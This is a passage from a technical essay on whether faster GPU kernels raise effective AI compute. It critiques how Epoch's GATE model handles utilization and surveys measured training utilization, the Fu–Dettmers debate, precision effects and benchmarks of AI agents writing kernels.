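The paper's table evidently swaps the default for the spending exponent with the bottom of its range, since the matching table for hardware has a default of 0.14 and a range starting at 0.0625. Using 0.0625 in the equation with the paper's θ_S would give initial software growth of 12 percent a year instead of 70 percent.

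Most of these discrepancies matter little, because the online version takes the initial growth rate as an input and fits θ_S to it. The exception is the returns, which Epoch counts among the settings that matter most. Epoch notes that progress can accelerate when returns are above 1 but slows when they are below 1, even as investment grows. The values in the online documentation are the safer choice for rebuilding GATE.

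### Peak speed in, operation counts in

Epoch bases hardware efficiency on Nvidia's H100 chip, taking its speed as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and its price as about $40,000. That gives roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per year per dollar, which Epoch rounds to 10¹⁸. The speed is close to the chip's peak at 16-bit precision, and the calculation assumes the chip sustains it all year, apparently with no discount for utilization. At the 21 percent utilization that the Beam developers reported for pretraining, the chip would deliver about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per year per dollar.

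Estimates of software efficiency (*S*) come from studies that count operations, so they miss the improvement from a better kernel. Hernandez and Brown chose this measure partly because arithmetic speed usually limited their own research more than memory or communication did. The main language-model evidence for *S*, the trend from Ho and colleagues, also relies on operation counts.

GATE's hardware variable already assumes perfect utilization, and the data behind its software variable can't reflect a change in utilization, so the model doesn't account for a rise from 21 to 42 percent.

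By Epoch's definition, a faster kernel belongs in *S*, but the growth rate and returns that Epoch assigned to *S* come from data that don't include kernels. According to the GATE documentation, developers should be indifferent between doubling *S* and doubling computation, and doubling throughput meets that test. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also lists "algorithm implementations" as part of software progress, alongside training techniques and architectures.

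GATE's starting stock of compute may reflect something like utilization. Epoch cites two estimates of the world's total, 10²⁹ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year, based on chip sales and the chips' specified speeds. It then cuts the figure to 10²⁸ because AI is unlikely to get all of that theoretical capacity. That reason concerns how owners allocate their chips, but the cut is easily large enough to cover low utilization as well.

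The model doesn't apply this cut to new chips, so it counts them differently from the starting stock. At Epoch's hardware efficiency, the starting stock would cost 10 billion dollars to buy, or a twentieth of one year's spending on chips. In the example above, about two-thirds of the stock after one year would be new chips counted at full peak speed. The figure for the largest training run at the start, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Google's Gemini Ultra, is an estimate of operations actually performed, so it already reflects real utilization.

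A constant error of this kind has little effect on the length of takeoff. If real throughput is a third of peak, GATE overstates physical compute by half an order of magnitude, while Epoch's range for the compute needed to automate every task spans eight orders of magnitude, from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. But a forecaster who multiplies GATE's compute by 2 to account for a kernel gain gives the new chips twice their peak speed, which is impossible. As in Davidson's model, the forecaster should first scale the hardware figure down to realized throughput.

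### What happens in each variable

Suppose a forecaster who has made that correction enters a twofold gain in *S*. This correctly doubles effective compute on old and new chips alike. But, as in Davidson's model, it also makes the next doubling harder for algorithm researchers, and it brings *S* closer to its ceiling. With spending unchanged, software growth drops from 70 percent a year to 52 percent using the paper's exponents, or to 60 percent using the documentation's.

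A gain entered in *H* applies only to new chips, and GATE's adjustment costs weaken even that effect. These costs depend on how fast total computing capacity grows, regardless of the number of chips. When each chip does twice as much, the model therefore treats the larger addition as harder to manufacture. That extra cost should not apply to a kernel improvement, which needs no new factories. With spending of 200 billion dollars a year, doubling *H* raises the capacity added in the first year by only 26 percent.

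Doubling the stock of physical compute has the opposite problem, because GATE then treats the chip industry as twice as large and able to expand more cheaply. The same 200 billion dollars therefore buys 56 percent more new chips. The new chips also lack the faster kernels. Doubling the stock and *H* together fixes both faults, because the two effects on adjustment costs cancel. But it still makes further hardware research harder, which slows the growth of *H* from 27.5 to 24.5 percent a year.

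The remedy for Davidson's model, a separate multiplier on all physical compute, would avoid these side effects too.

GATE can reasonably represent a gain that speeds up only the running of finished models. The number of "digital workers" on a task equals the compute assigned to it divided by the compute each worker needs, so halving that requirement has the same effect as doubling serving speed. In Epoch's settings, this means lowering the minimum runtime requirement by 0.30 orders of magnitude from its default of 10¹⁵ FLOP a year. However, that requirement is constant, so the gain would apply from 2025 onward rather than from when engineers achieve it.

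### What GATE leaves out of research

A kernel gain has less effect on later research in GATE than in Davidson's model. Davidson's model splits software and hardware research into many tasks, and the share of tasks AI has automated, along with compute for experiments, determines the research input. In GATE, the research input is money, which Epoch chose to avoid tracking human and AI researchers separately. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the write-up of a newer forecasting model, describes both models as working like Davidson's, which is wrong for GATE.

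In GATE, doubling throughput helps research only indirectly. The extra compute automates tasks and raises economic output, and the planner can then spend some of the added output on research. With a spending exponent of 0.14, doubling the research budget speeds up software progress by only 10 percent. GATE is a poor tool for judging whether kernel gains compound because it leaves out the most direct way they could, with the extra compute going straight to more experiments and more AI researchers.

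### The ceiling on software

Epoch calls its maximum for *S* "highly speculative" and supports it with three rough arguments.

One of them estimates the least compute that could train an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures. A theoretical result suggests that a model needs at least as many parameters as the number of items it must fit times the number of dimensions in the data. Epoch uses 1,000 image classes and 40 dimensions, or 40,000 parameters, and assumes 400 tokens per image and, in effect, one image per class. At the standard six operations per parameter per token, training would take about 10¹¹ FLOP. A leading classifier used 4 × 10²¹, so there might be room for ten orders of magnitude of improvement. However, one example per class is a very generous assumption, and the estimate is weak evidence about language models.

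Another argument compares AI training with the human brain. Davidson's central training requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP, while a person's brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years. If algorithms could become as efficient as the brain, software could improve by 12 orders of magnitude, which Epoch treats as a rough upper limit.

The default rests mainly on extrapolation. Algorithms have improved by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 4 orders of magnitude since 2014, and Epoch thinks another 4 is more likely than not. Ho and colleagues supply the language-model half of that trend. Their rate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they observe no gain even half that large in their data, and they think some innovations may stop helping as models get bigger.

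All three arguments compare the number of operations needed for a result and leave out chip speed and running time, so they don't bear on how much faster a kernel could run. At a starting utilization of 21 percent, better kernels can multiply throughput by less than 5, but if a forecaster puts kernel gains into *S*, GATE will let those gains continue toward a factor of 10,000.

The ceiling on *H* doesn't show where a throughput gain belongs either, because Epoch derives it from the energy that each operation needs, so it limits the peak speed of future chips. Epoch estimates that chips could reach 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule with 4-bit numbers and 3 × 10¹⁴ with 16-bit numbers. It uses the 4-bit figure for the ceiling although the H100's starting speed is for 16-bit numbers, so about 1.2 of the 5 orders of magnitude between the start and the ceiling come from using shorter numbers.

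### Limitations and warnings

The technical paper's limitations section covers the lack of data constraints, simplified labor markets and the absence of competing companies, among other things. It does not mention utilization by name, but Epoch acknowledges the closely related problem that a single measure of effective compute cannot distinguish work that many chips can share from work that must happen in sequence. Epoch cites an analysis by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who found that moving data between chips could severely limit training runs somewhere beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP.

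GATE's defaults imply training runs in that range. Full automation takes 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP. Even if software gains reach their ceiling of 10⁴ and extra run-time compute replaces as much training compute as Epoch allows (2.5 orders of magnitude), the training run still needs at least 10³⁰ physical FLOP. Utilization may well fall as runs approach that size. Some future work on kernels and networking would then only offset the loss, so counting all of it as a gain on top of GATE's peak-speed compute would be too optimistic.

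In the documentation, Epoch calls the model's results "conditional forecasts" that depend on the chosen assumptions, not its own predictions, and recommends the model for studying the general pattern of automation. In the notes to the online version, Epoch warns that the numbers are much less reliable than the pattern and that the solver sometimes fails to find the best plan. It advises users who get a surprising result to change the settings slightly and see whether it persists. That check is essential for a kernel gain, since a shift of a few months in a model with yearly steps could easily come from the solver.

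The early years of a *GATE* simulation deserve the most suspicion. With the default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20 percent of world output to AI, nearly 20 trillion dollars a year, which Epoch calls unrealistic. That is about 100 times Epoch's estimate of what AI companies spent on computing in 2024. These early years are also when a two- or threefold gain on existing chips would matter most, because the planner buys so many new chips that the existing ones soon make up a small share of the total.

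## Measuring the unused throughput on existing chips

To add a kernel gain to Davidson's model or to GATE, a forecaster needs to know how much faster the installed chips could run. The maximum speedup is one divided by current utilization, so the estimate is only as accurate as the utilization figure. Companies quote utilization for a run at its best, for a run averaged over weeks, or for a whole fleet, and they calculate it against different definitions of peak throughput.

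### Three layers of loss

A fleet loses throughput in three places. Some chips have no job to run. Chips that do have a job spend part of their time on work that doesn't count, such as warming up after a restart. And a job that is running properly still reaches only part of peak, which is its MFU. These losses multiply:

$$\text{fleet utilization} = \text{share of chips in use} \times \text{share of time on work that counts} \times \text{MFU}$$

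Suppose a company has 80 percent of its chips in use, those chips spend 90 percent of their time on productive work, and MFU is 35 percent. Fleet utilization is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.35, or about 25 percent of peak. Kernels that double MFU to 70 percent would raise fleet utilization to about 50 percent.

In this example, the whole fleet could gain at most a factor of 4, but better kernels improve only the last layer, where the limit is 1/0.35, or about 2.9. The remaining factor of 1.4 would have to come from better scheduling and fewer crashes. A forecaster who uses 4 as the limit on kernel work overestimates the possible gain.

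The second layer can be hard to separate from the third. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives pretraining figures of 21 percent in steady state and 18 percent with restarts, which imply that about 86 percent of the time was productive. The 18 percent already includes restart losses, so multiplying it by a further allowance for restarts would subtract them twice. The report also notes that later training stages can lose time because the chips that train on generated answers have to wait for the chips that generate them.

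Even the limit of 2.9 is too high, because chips can't sustain their specified peak. In the Nvidia paper *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) continuously ran one large 16-bit matrix multiplication, which is close to the ideal workload for a GPU, on an H100. The chip's power and temperature controls kept lowering its clock speed, which averaged 1,352 MHz rather than the 1,830 MHz assumed in the specified peak. At that speed, the chip would have reached only 74 percent of peak even with its arithmetic units busy on every cycle. In a similar test on the newer GB200, utilization was about 55 percent.

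If the ceiling is 74 percent, the job at 35 percent could speed up by 2.1×, compared with 2.9× if the ceiling were 100 percent. A few matrix sizes on two kinds of chip are weak evidence for a universal ceiling, and better cooling might raise it, but 74 percent is more realistic than 100 percent.

### The roofline model

The roofline model shows which operations could come near the ceiling and which never will. Every operation does some arithmetic and moves some data, and the ratio between them, in FLOP per byte, is its intensity. The highest throughput it can reach is

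$$\text{throughput} = \min(\text{peak FLOP/s},\ \text{intensity} \times \text{memory bandwidth})$$

On a graph of throughput against intensity, this line slopes upward until it meets the peak and then runs flat, like a roof. An operation under the sloping part can't reach the peak unless its kernel is rewritten to move less data.

Generating text is the clearest case. *We wouldn't build a GPU today* considers a model with 70 billion parameters, which takes up about 140 GB in 16-bit format. The chip has to read all 140 GB to generate one token. Nvidia's B200 reads 8 TB per second, so it can produce at most about 57 tokens per second. Each token needs 2 FLOP per parameter, so the chip performs at most 8 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Chips of this generation have a 16-bit peak of roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so even a perfect kernel would reach only 0.3 percent of peak.

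Companies avoid this by answering many users at once, because one pass through the weights can serve all of them. The operation above has an intensity of 1 FLOP per byte and the chip needs about 310 FLOPs per byte to stay busy, so in principle 310 simultaneous users would be enough. But each user also needs a private cache of the model's intermediate results for the conversation so far. Suppose the cache takes 1 GB per user and the chip has 190 GB of memory. The weights leave room for 50 users. Each step then reads 190 GB in about 24 milliseconds and produces 50 tokens, or 2,100 tokens a second, which is 12 percent of the chip's peak throughput.

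If the company's actual kernels reach 6 percent of the chip's peak throughput, better kernels can double throughput. Most of the 17-fold gap to peak (1/0.06) can't be closed for this model on this chip.

The same reasoning applies to a whole job. The shortest possible times for each operation add up to a minimum time for the job, and the actual time divided by that minimum is the largest speedup that faster kernels can deliver. A kernel that combines several operations can take less time than the sum of their minimums, because it avoids writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back.

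Training processes many tokens at once, which reduces the time spent reading weights per token. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* therefore assumes that arithmetic usually limits the speed of production training. The measurements don't fit this assumption well, because a chip running at 20 percent of its peak arithmetic rate spends most of its time waiting.

### Measured utilization in training

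The widest published measurement comes from Nvidia. Pedersen and colleagues found that training MFU averaged about 20 percent over two weeks on a group of the company's large internal clusters, below the 35 to 50 percent they say is considered healthy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* similarly advises developers to aim for more than 40 percent. MFU data were available for only about a fifth of the workloads on Nvidia's clusters, so the average for the rest is unknown.

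The same paper examines 608 training jobs that one Nvidia research group ran on H100s in August and September 2025. Their mean MFU was 25 percent, or about 23 percent by our calculation when each job is weighted by its number of chips. The 49 jobs that used 1,024 chips averaged 35 percent, while the nine largest, on 5,888 chips, averaged under 14 percent. Large jobs did not consistently fall far below the overall mean, though, as those on 2,944 chips averaged 24 percent.

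Pedersen and colleagues could check these figures against the hardware. They read counters on each chip that record how often its matrix units are working, and adjusted for clock speed. This method requires no information about the model, whereas MFU depends on a correct count of the operations each token needs.

That calculation was badly wrong for one mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The job reported an MFU of 54 percent, which made it look like one of the best on the fleet, but the counters showed 26 percent. The training software had calculated the MFU as if the experts worked on vectors of 2,048 numbers, but the model first compressed the vectors to 512. The corrected MFU was 18 percent. A forecaster who used the original figure would have put the upper limit at less than 2×, when it was above 5×.

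The counters overstate useful work because they include arithmetic that doesn't affect the result. Kernels cut matrices into tiles of fixed size and fill the leftover space with zeros. This padding adds 2 to 3 percent to the count on average for large matrices of convenient dimensions, but it can add more than 50 percent for matrices smaller than 512 on a side.

Mixture-of-experts models seem to run at lower utilization than others because their GPUs have to communicate more. Developers usually place different experts on different GPUs. As the notes *token economics* (2026) explain, any GPU may need to send a token to any expert, so every GPU has to exchange data with all the others, first to send tokens to the experts and then to return the results. According to the notes, developers accept this because sparse models need fewer active parameters for the same quality. One with 370 million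 matched a dense model with 1.3 billion, about 3.5 times as many. If the sparse design halves utilization but needs 3.5 times fewer operations, it still comes out 1.75 times ahead, so some of the apparent waste is a side effect of an algorithmic gain.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports sustained throughput of 558 trillion FLOP/s per chip on 128 H100s, or 56 percent of the 16-bit peak. That is the highest figure here for a real training run, and it is above the level Nvidia considers healthy. However, a run on only 128 chips requires far less communication between chips than frontier training runs do.

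MFU figures for frontier runs depend heavily on which peak throughput is used. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) puts DeepSeek-V3's MFU at roughly 20 percent. Baobao Algorithm Notes' *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?* derives about 37 percent from public data and describes that as a 60 percent improvement on the previous version. For a rough check, DeepSeek's technical report lists 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, processed in about 2.66 million GPU-hours. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, each chip averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

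DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same peak for this kind of arithmetic. The result is 35 percent of the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, or 17 percent of the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, so the lower figure is the fairer measure of what the chips could have done. The two published estimates probably differ mainly because they use different peaks.

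Meta's Llama 4 gives almost the same result. When Meta announced it in April 2025, it said that training of the largest version had reached 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU with 8-bit numbers on 32,000 GPUs. Assuming these were H100s, that is 20 percent of the 8-bit peak and 39 percent of the 16-bit peak.

SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall*, written when the A100 was the standard chip, predicted 40 to 60 percent utilization on large runs, with little room to go higher.

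| Source | Workload | Utilization | Peak per chip, in trillions of FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, November 2026 | Pretraining | 21% steady, 18% average | 2,250 (B300, 16-bit) |
| Pedersen and colleagues, May 2026 | Nvidia clusters, two weeks | About 20% | Not stated |
| Pedersen and colleagues, May 2026 | 608 training jobs from 2025 | 25% | 989 (H100, 16-bit) |
| *Deep Ignorance*, August 2025 | Training on 128 chips | 56% | 989 (H100, 16-bit) |
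| Meta, April 2025 | Largest Llama 4 model | 20% or 39% | 1,978 (8-bit) or 989 (16-bit) |
| DeepSeek, December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 pretraining | 17% or 35% | 1,978 (8-bit) or 989 (16-bit) |
| SemiAnalysis, A100 era | Estimate for large runs | 40–60% | Not stated |

The evidence for inference is much weaker. Together AI's article says inference utilization is often in the single digits, but gives no measurements. The figure is plausible given the roofline example, in which a perfect kernel reached 12 percent.

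### The Fu–Dettmers dispute

In December 2025, Tim Dettmers argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that hardware has nearly run out of improvements and that computing is close to its physical limits. Dettmers teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, works at the Allen Institute for AI, and is known for running models on numbers with fewer bits. A week later, Together AI published its summary of a reply by Dan Fu, who argued that current chips have a great deal of unused capacity. The two debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*. According to the episode notes, Fu teaches at the University of California San Diego and is Together AI's vice president of kernels.

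Fu has a commercial interest in the answer, since Together AI sells optimized inference and benefits if customers believe that good kernels can make their chips much faster. He also has unusually direct evidence from his work on FlashAttention.

Fu starts from the 20 percent utilization figure for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, which holds up when measured against the 8-bit peak. Together AI goes further in its summary, saying that designing software and hardware together will unlock the next order of magnitude. A run at 20 percent can speed up by at most 5×, so a 10× gain requires another doubling. The summary mentions 4-bit training, which doubles the peak again on chips that support it. Reaching 10× would then require perfect utilization at a precision that most developers were not yet using for training. That seems out of reach on installed chips, particularly as older ones have no 4-bit arithmetic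 units.

Fu also argues that today's models are a lagging indicator, because developers trained them on older chips and clusters of more than 100,000 newer chips have yet to show their effect. This may well be right, but it concerns new hardware and doesn't increase the headroom on existing chips.

Dettmers's strongest point is that smaller transistors improve arithmetic much faster than data movement. Chip makers can therefore add arithmetic units that the memory can't feed, which results in what he calls "useless FLOPS". If he is right, low utilization partly reflects an inflated peak, and better code can't recover that part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* supports him on the trend. It finds that the largest training run the H100 can do efficiently is smaller than the A100's, even though the H100 is faster at arithmetic, because its memory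 and its links to other chips have improved less.

But memory doesn't explain all of the gap in training. The *Deep Ignorance* run reached 56 percent on H100s, so the chip's memory bandwidth alone doesn't limit a job to 25 percent. Kernels such as FlashAttention can also reduce how much data a job moves.

Dettmers also argues that GPUs stopped improving in performance per cost around 2018 and then gained only a series of one-off features: 16-bit numbers, matrix units, faster memory, better hardware for moving blocks of data, then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. The claim that performance per cost stalled is doubtful. Pedersen and colleagues list 16-bit matrix throughput of 125 trillion FLOP/s for the V100, which already had matrix units, 989 trillion for the H100 and 2,500 trillion for the GB200. For performance per dollar to have stayed flat, a GB200 would have to cost 20 times as much as a V100.

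The list of features may still be close to complete, but for forecasts about existing chips, it matters more whether software already uses those features. Software can lag for years after hardware runs out of new features. In May 2026, Pedersen and colleagues noted that PyTorch still lacked full native support for 4-bit matrix multiplication on the GB200, and they had to use an internal program to test it.

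On inference, Dettmers writes that efficient large-scale deployment is "largely a solved engineering problem" and that the leading companies have no fundamental advantage in it. He expects improvements at the level of whole racks to run out in 2026 or 2027. But he also writes in that essay that the standard open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, are inefficient at small scale. With better software, he thinks, small operators could run a model of about 300 billion parameters as efficiently as OpenAI or Anthropic run theirs. That would be a substantial gain for anyone outside the largest companies, on chips they already have. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he says he left efficiency research partly because its returns were diminishing, which fits his view that the remaining work is more engineering than research.

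Dettmers is mostly asking whether peak throughput will keep rising, while Fu is asking how far existing jobs fall short of it. For Fu's question, a reasonable benchmark is the best-run job in the table, *Deep Ignorance*, which reached 56 percent of the 16-bit peak. Matching it would be a gain of about 1.5× from the 35 or 39 percent that DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 reached, and 2.2 to 2.8× from the 20 to 25 percent typical of Nvidia's internal jobs. Both estimates are probably on the high side for very large runs, where communication is harder to overlap with computation.

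### Why the peak moves

These estimates hold precision fixed, but developers can change it. Halving the number of bits doubles the operations a chip can do per second, if it has units for the shorter format. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,978 trillion at 8 bits. The GB200 also has 4-bit units, which peak at four times its 16-bit rate.

Real kernels get most of this increase. In tests by Pedersen and colleagues on large matrices, 8-bit multiplication on a GB200 was about 1.8 times as fast as 16-bit, and 4-bit about 3.4 times as fast. The kernels fall short of the full increase partly because each small block of numbers needs its own scaling factor, which adds bookkeeping.

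Four-bit numbers used to be too inaccurate for most purposes because four bits can represent only sixteen levels. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, report that Nvidia's 4-bit format now supports both training and inference at close to 16-bit accuracy. This partly supports Fu, who had counted 4-bit training as headroom. Dettmers's main point still holds, because there is little left to gain below four bits. He argues that any further change of format would only trade memory savings against speed.

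For jobs limited by memory, lower precision can raise throughput by more than it raises the chip's peak. In the roofline example, 8-bit numbers would shrink the weights from 140 GB to 70 GB and each user's cache to 0.5 GB, so the chip could hold 240 users instead of 50. Each step would still read 190 GB and take about 24 milliseconds, so throughput would rise 4.8-fold, assuming the answers remained good enough. Utilization would rise only 2.4-fold, from 12 percent of the 16-bit peak to 28 percent of the 8-bit peak, because the 8-bit peak is twice as high.

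Lower precision can have almost no effect on throughput in large training runs. During one Nvidia pretraining run on 6,144 chips, engineers switched several times from a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit numbers to 16-bit only, to find bugs. Pedersen and colleagues found that throughput per chip stayed about the same, so arithmetic was evidently not the limit. Reported MFU still rose at 16 bits, because it is measured against the chip's peak throughput, which is lower at that precision.

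Some benchmarks don't adjust that peak to the precision of the job. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), for instance, divides by the 16-bit peak of the chip a developer declares, so a well-tuned 8-bit job could in principle score above 100 percent.

The upper limit for existing chips should be based on their peak at the lowest precision that they support and the job can tolerate. A job running at 35 percent of an H100's 16-bit peak has a limit of 2.9× if it has to stay at 16 bits and 5.7× if it can move to 8. DeepSeek-V3 already used 8 bits, so its limit of 5.8× includes no further gain from lower precision on those chips. Counting the switch to 8 bits and the higher peak as separate gains would count the same improvement twice.

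New model designs also affect the limit by changing which operations a chip spends its time on. Nvidia's 608 jobs included models that combine attention, mixture-of-experts layers and Mamba, a newer way of relating tokens to one another. Later runs of a similar design on 1,536 chips reached only about 18 percent. Kernels for a new design are less mature than those for plain matrix multiplication, so some room for improvement returns when designs change, as it does with each new generation of chips.

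Developers can also design the model to suit the chip. On the page for Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis argues that tuning the model, kernels and chip together can turn several twofold gains into a hundredfold one. For example, he says DeepSeek designed its experts around the H100's generation of chips, and Google's chips struggle to run them. Better kernels can give at most a fivefold gain on chips that start at 20 percent utilization, so a hundredfold gain would have to include new silicon and algorithmic savings.

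### How the starting code determines the gain

Programs can be made thousands of times faster, but only if they start out very slow. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) multiplied two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an 18-core computer. They started with a few lines of plain Python that took about seven hours to run, then improved the program in steps.

| Version | Running time | Speedup over Python | Share of peak |
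|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 s | 1× | Under 0.001% |
| Java | 2,373 s | 11× | 0.01% |
| C | 543 s | 47× | 0.03% |
| C on all cores | 70 s | 366× | 0.24% |
| With better use of fast memory | 3.8 s | 6,727× | 4.3% |
| With vector instructions | 1.1 s | 23,224× | 15% |
| With hand-chosen vector instructions | 0.41 s | 62,806× | 40% |

Each version does essentially the same arithmetic on the same machine, but the reported gain depends on the starting version. The final program is more than 60,000× as fast as the Python program, 9× as fast as the version at 4.3 percent of peak, and 2.7× as fast as the version at 15 percent. On that computer, it could speed up by at most another 2.5× without a method that needs fewer operations.

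Frontier training runs, which reach 17 to 21 percent of their stated peaks, correspond to the later rows of this table. Many ordinary jobs have simpler problems. A team at Nvidia training a robot model on 256 H100s noticed from the hardware counters that utilization was lower than expected. Someone had left a debugging setting on, which made the chips wait for extra checks every time they exchanged data. Turning it off raised utilization 2.5-fold without any kernel work, an improvement as large as most plausible kernel gains.

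## Converting a kernel speedup into a fleet-wide multiplier

The debugging setting that Nvidia's robotics team switched off had slowed the whole training job, whereas a faster kernel saves time only while the chip is running that kernel. To convert a kernel speedup to *u*, a forecaster needs to know what share of the job's time the kernel took and how good the replaced code was.

### Amdahl's law and AlphaEvolve

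The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the arithmetic in 1967. If a kernel takes a fraction *f* of a job's running time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

*AutoKernel* (2026), a system in which an agent tunes a model's kernels one after another, uses this formula to choose where to spend effort. If a kernel takes 40 percent of a job's time, doubling the kernel's speed makes the job 1/(0.6 + 0.2), or 1.25, times as fast. Even if the kernel took no time at all, the job would be only 1.67 times as fast.

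Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a coding agent in which Gemini models propose programs and automated tests score them. Google used it on a matrix multiplication kernel that helps train Gemini. VentureBeat reported that the kernel became 23 percent faster and training time fell by 1 percent.

A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 19 percent less time. If that saved 1 percent of total training time, the kernel originally took about 5 percent of it (0.01/0.187). Even an instantaneous kernel would have cut training time by only about 5 percent, for a *u* of 1.06. The kernel's share is now about 4.4 percent, so another 23 percent speedup would save only 0.8 percent. AlphaEvolve also made an attention kernel 32 percent faster, but we can't convert that figure into a fleet-wide multiplier without knowing the kernel's share of running time.

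AlphaEvolve's scheduling gain needs no such conversion. Some machines in a data center run out of one resource, such as memory, while their processors still have spare capacity. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for placing jobs that recovered 0.7 percent of Google's total computing resources. The rule raises the share of machines in use, which faster kernels don't affect. The 0.7 percent is for all of Google's computers, so the gain on AI chips alone could be larger or smaller.

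Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a follow-up a year later, covers many more uses. The news aggregator daily.dev lists a 20 percent cut in redundant writing by Google's Spanner database and a 9 percent cut in software storage, neither of which speeds up AI chips. Among customers, the payments company Klarna reported doubling its transformer training speed, and the chemistry software company Schrödinger reported training models of the forces between atoms four times as fast. These look like speedups of the whole training job. Both companies probably started from code less well tuned than Google's, which would explain why they gained much more than the 1 percent Google saved on Gemini.

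### The baseline problem

METR measured a 2× gain over plain PyTorch in February 2025, but it judged that none of its agents' kernels were as sophisticated as the best open-source kernels written by experts. The agents also failed when METR asked them to adapt FlashAttention 2 to new constraints.

AI agents have since surpassed that result. In September 2025, Wei, Sun and colleagues reported in *Astra* that cooperating agents had sped up kernels from SGLang, an open-source serving program, by 1.32× on average. At Meta, the agents in *KernelEvolve* (2025) achieved speedups of 1.5 to 2× on production workloads by merging a matrix multiplication with the normalization step next to it, which kept more data in fast on-chip memory.

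Attention is a harder test because engineers have tuned it for years. In *AVO* (Chen, Ye et al., 2026), an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on an attention kernel for Nvidia's B200 for seven days without human help, trying more than 500 ideas and keeping 40 versions. For causal attention, in which each token looks only at earlier ones, the final kernel ran 0.4 to 3.5 percent faster than cuDNN, Nvidia's closed-source library, and 5 to 10.5 percent faster than FlashAttention-4. For non-causal attention on shorter texts, the differences were within measurement noise.

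These gains are small partly because the existing kernels were already good. The agent's kernel reached up to 1,668 trillion FLOP/s, about two-thirds of the chip's 16-bit peak, so a perfect kernel could be at most 1.5 times faster. On GatedDeltaNet, a newer alternative to attention, the same method beat the expert-written library by up to 4.1×.

The strongest evidence that agents can now beat experts more generally comes from *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It tests agents on 26 kernel tasks from language-model training and serving for which experts had already written fast versions. Agents had up to 350 turns on each task to write their own kernel for a B200. Without hints, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol all got all 26 right. GPT-6 Astra's kernels were on average 1.15 times as fast as the experts', while the other two models' kernels ran at less than 60 percent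 of expert speed. When given written explanations of the experts' designs, without the code, GPT-6 Astra reached 1.43 times expert speed, and Opus 4.8 roughly matched the experts.

Li and colleagues measured these speeds relative to the first correct kernel that Claude Fable 5 wrote for each task. GPT-6 Astra scores 2.68, the experts 2.33 and plain PyTorch 0.056. The same GPT-6 Astra kernels are therefore 1.15 times as fast as the experts', 2.7 times as fast as Claude Fable 5's first correct ones and 48 times as fast as PyTorch.

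The gap between baselines was even wider in a 2026 contest at MLSys, a machine learning systems conference. Teams used agents to write kernels for the B200, and the organizers compared these kernels with FlashInfer, an open-source library of expert-written serving kernels. Two teams published their methods, one from Intellifusion in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) and one from Baidu in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026).

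| Agents' kernels | Chip | Speedup over plain PyTorch | Speedup over expert kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, best of several models | H100 | 2.0× | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues, causal attention | B200 | Not measured | 1.004–1.035× (cuDNN) |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra, 26 tasks | B200 | 48× | 1.15× |
| Luo and colleagues, token selection for sparse attention | B200 | 1,101× | 21× |
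| Luo and colleagues, sparse attention | B200 | 181× | 18× |
| Luo and colleagues, mixture-of-experts layer | B200 | 93× | 2.0× |
| Shui and colleagues, GatedDeltaNet, reading a prompt | B200 | 21,078× | 13.7× |
| Shui and colleagues, GatedDeltaNet, generating text | B200 | 7,970× | 1.12× |
| Shui and colleagues, mixture-of-experts layer | B200 | 64× | 1.62× |

The PyTorch column is almost useless for forecasting. For a GatedDeltaNet prompt, the PyTorch version takes about 1.1 seconds on average, FlashInfer takes 0.7 milliseconds (1,539 times as fast as PyTorch) and Baidu's kernel takes 0.05 milliseconds (21,078 times as fast). No company would serve a model that spends a second on one operation, so no working fleet could gain 21,078× by switching to Baidu's kernel.

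Expert kernels are a better baseline, but the measured speedup still depends on how much effort the experts had put in. The three largest gains over FlashInfer, between 13.7× and 21×, are on recently adopted operations. The teams gained 1.6 to 2× over FlashInfer's mixture-of-experts kernel, which was already better optimized. In the contest's official evaluation, the Intellifusion kernel scored 1.71×.

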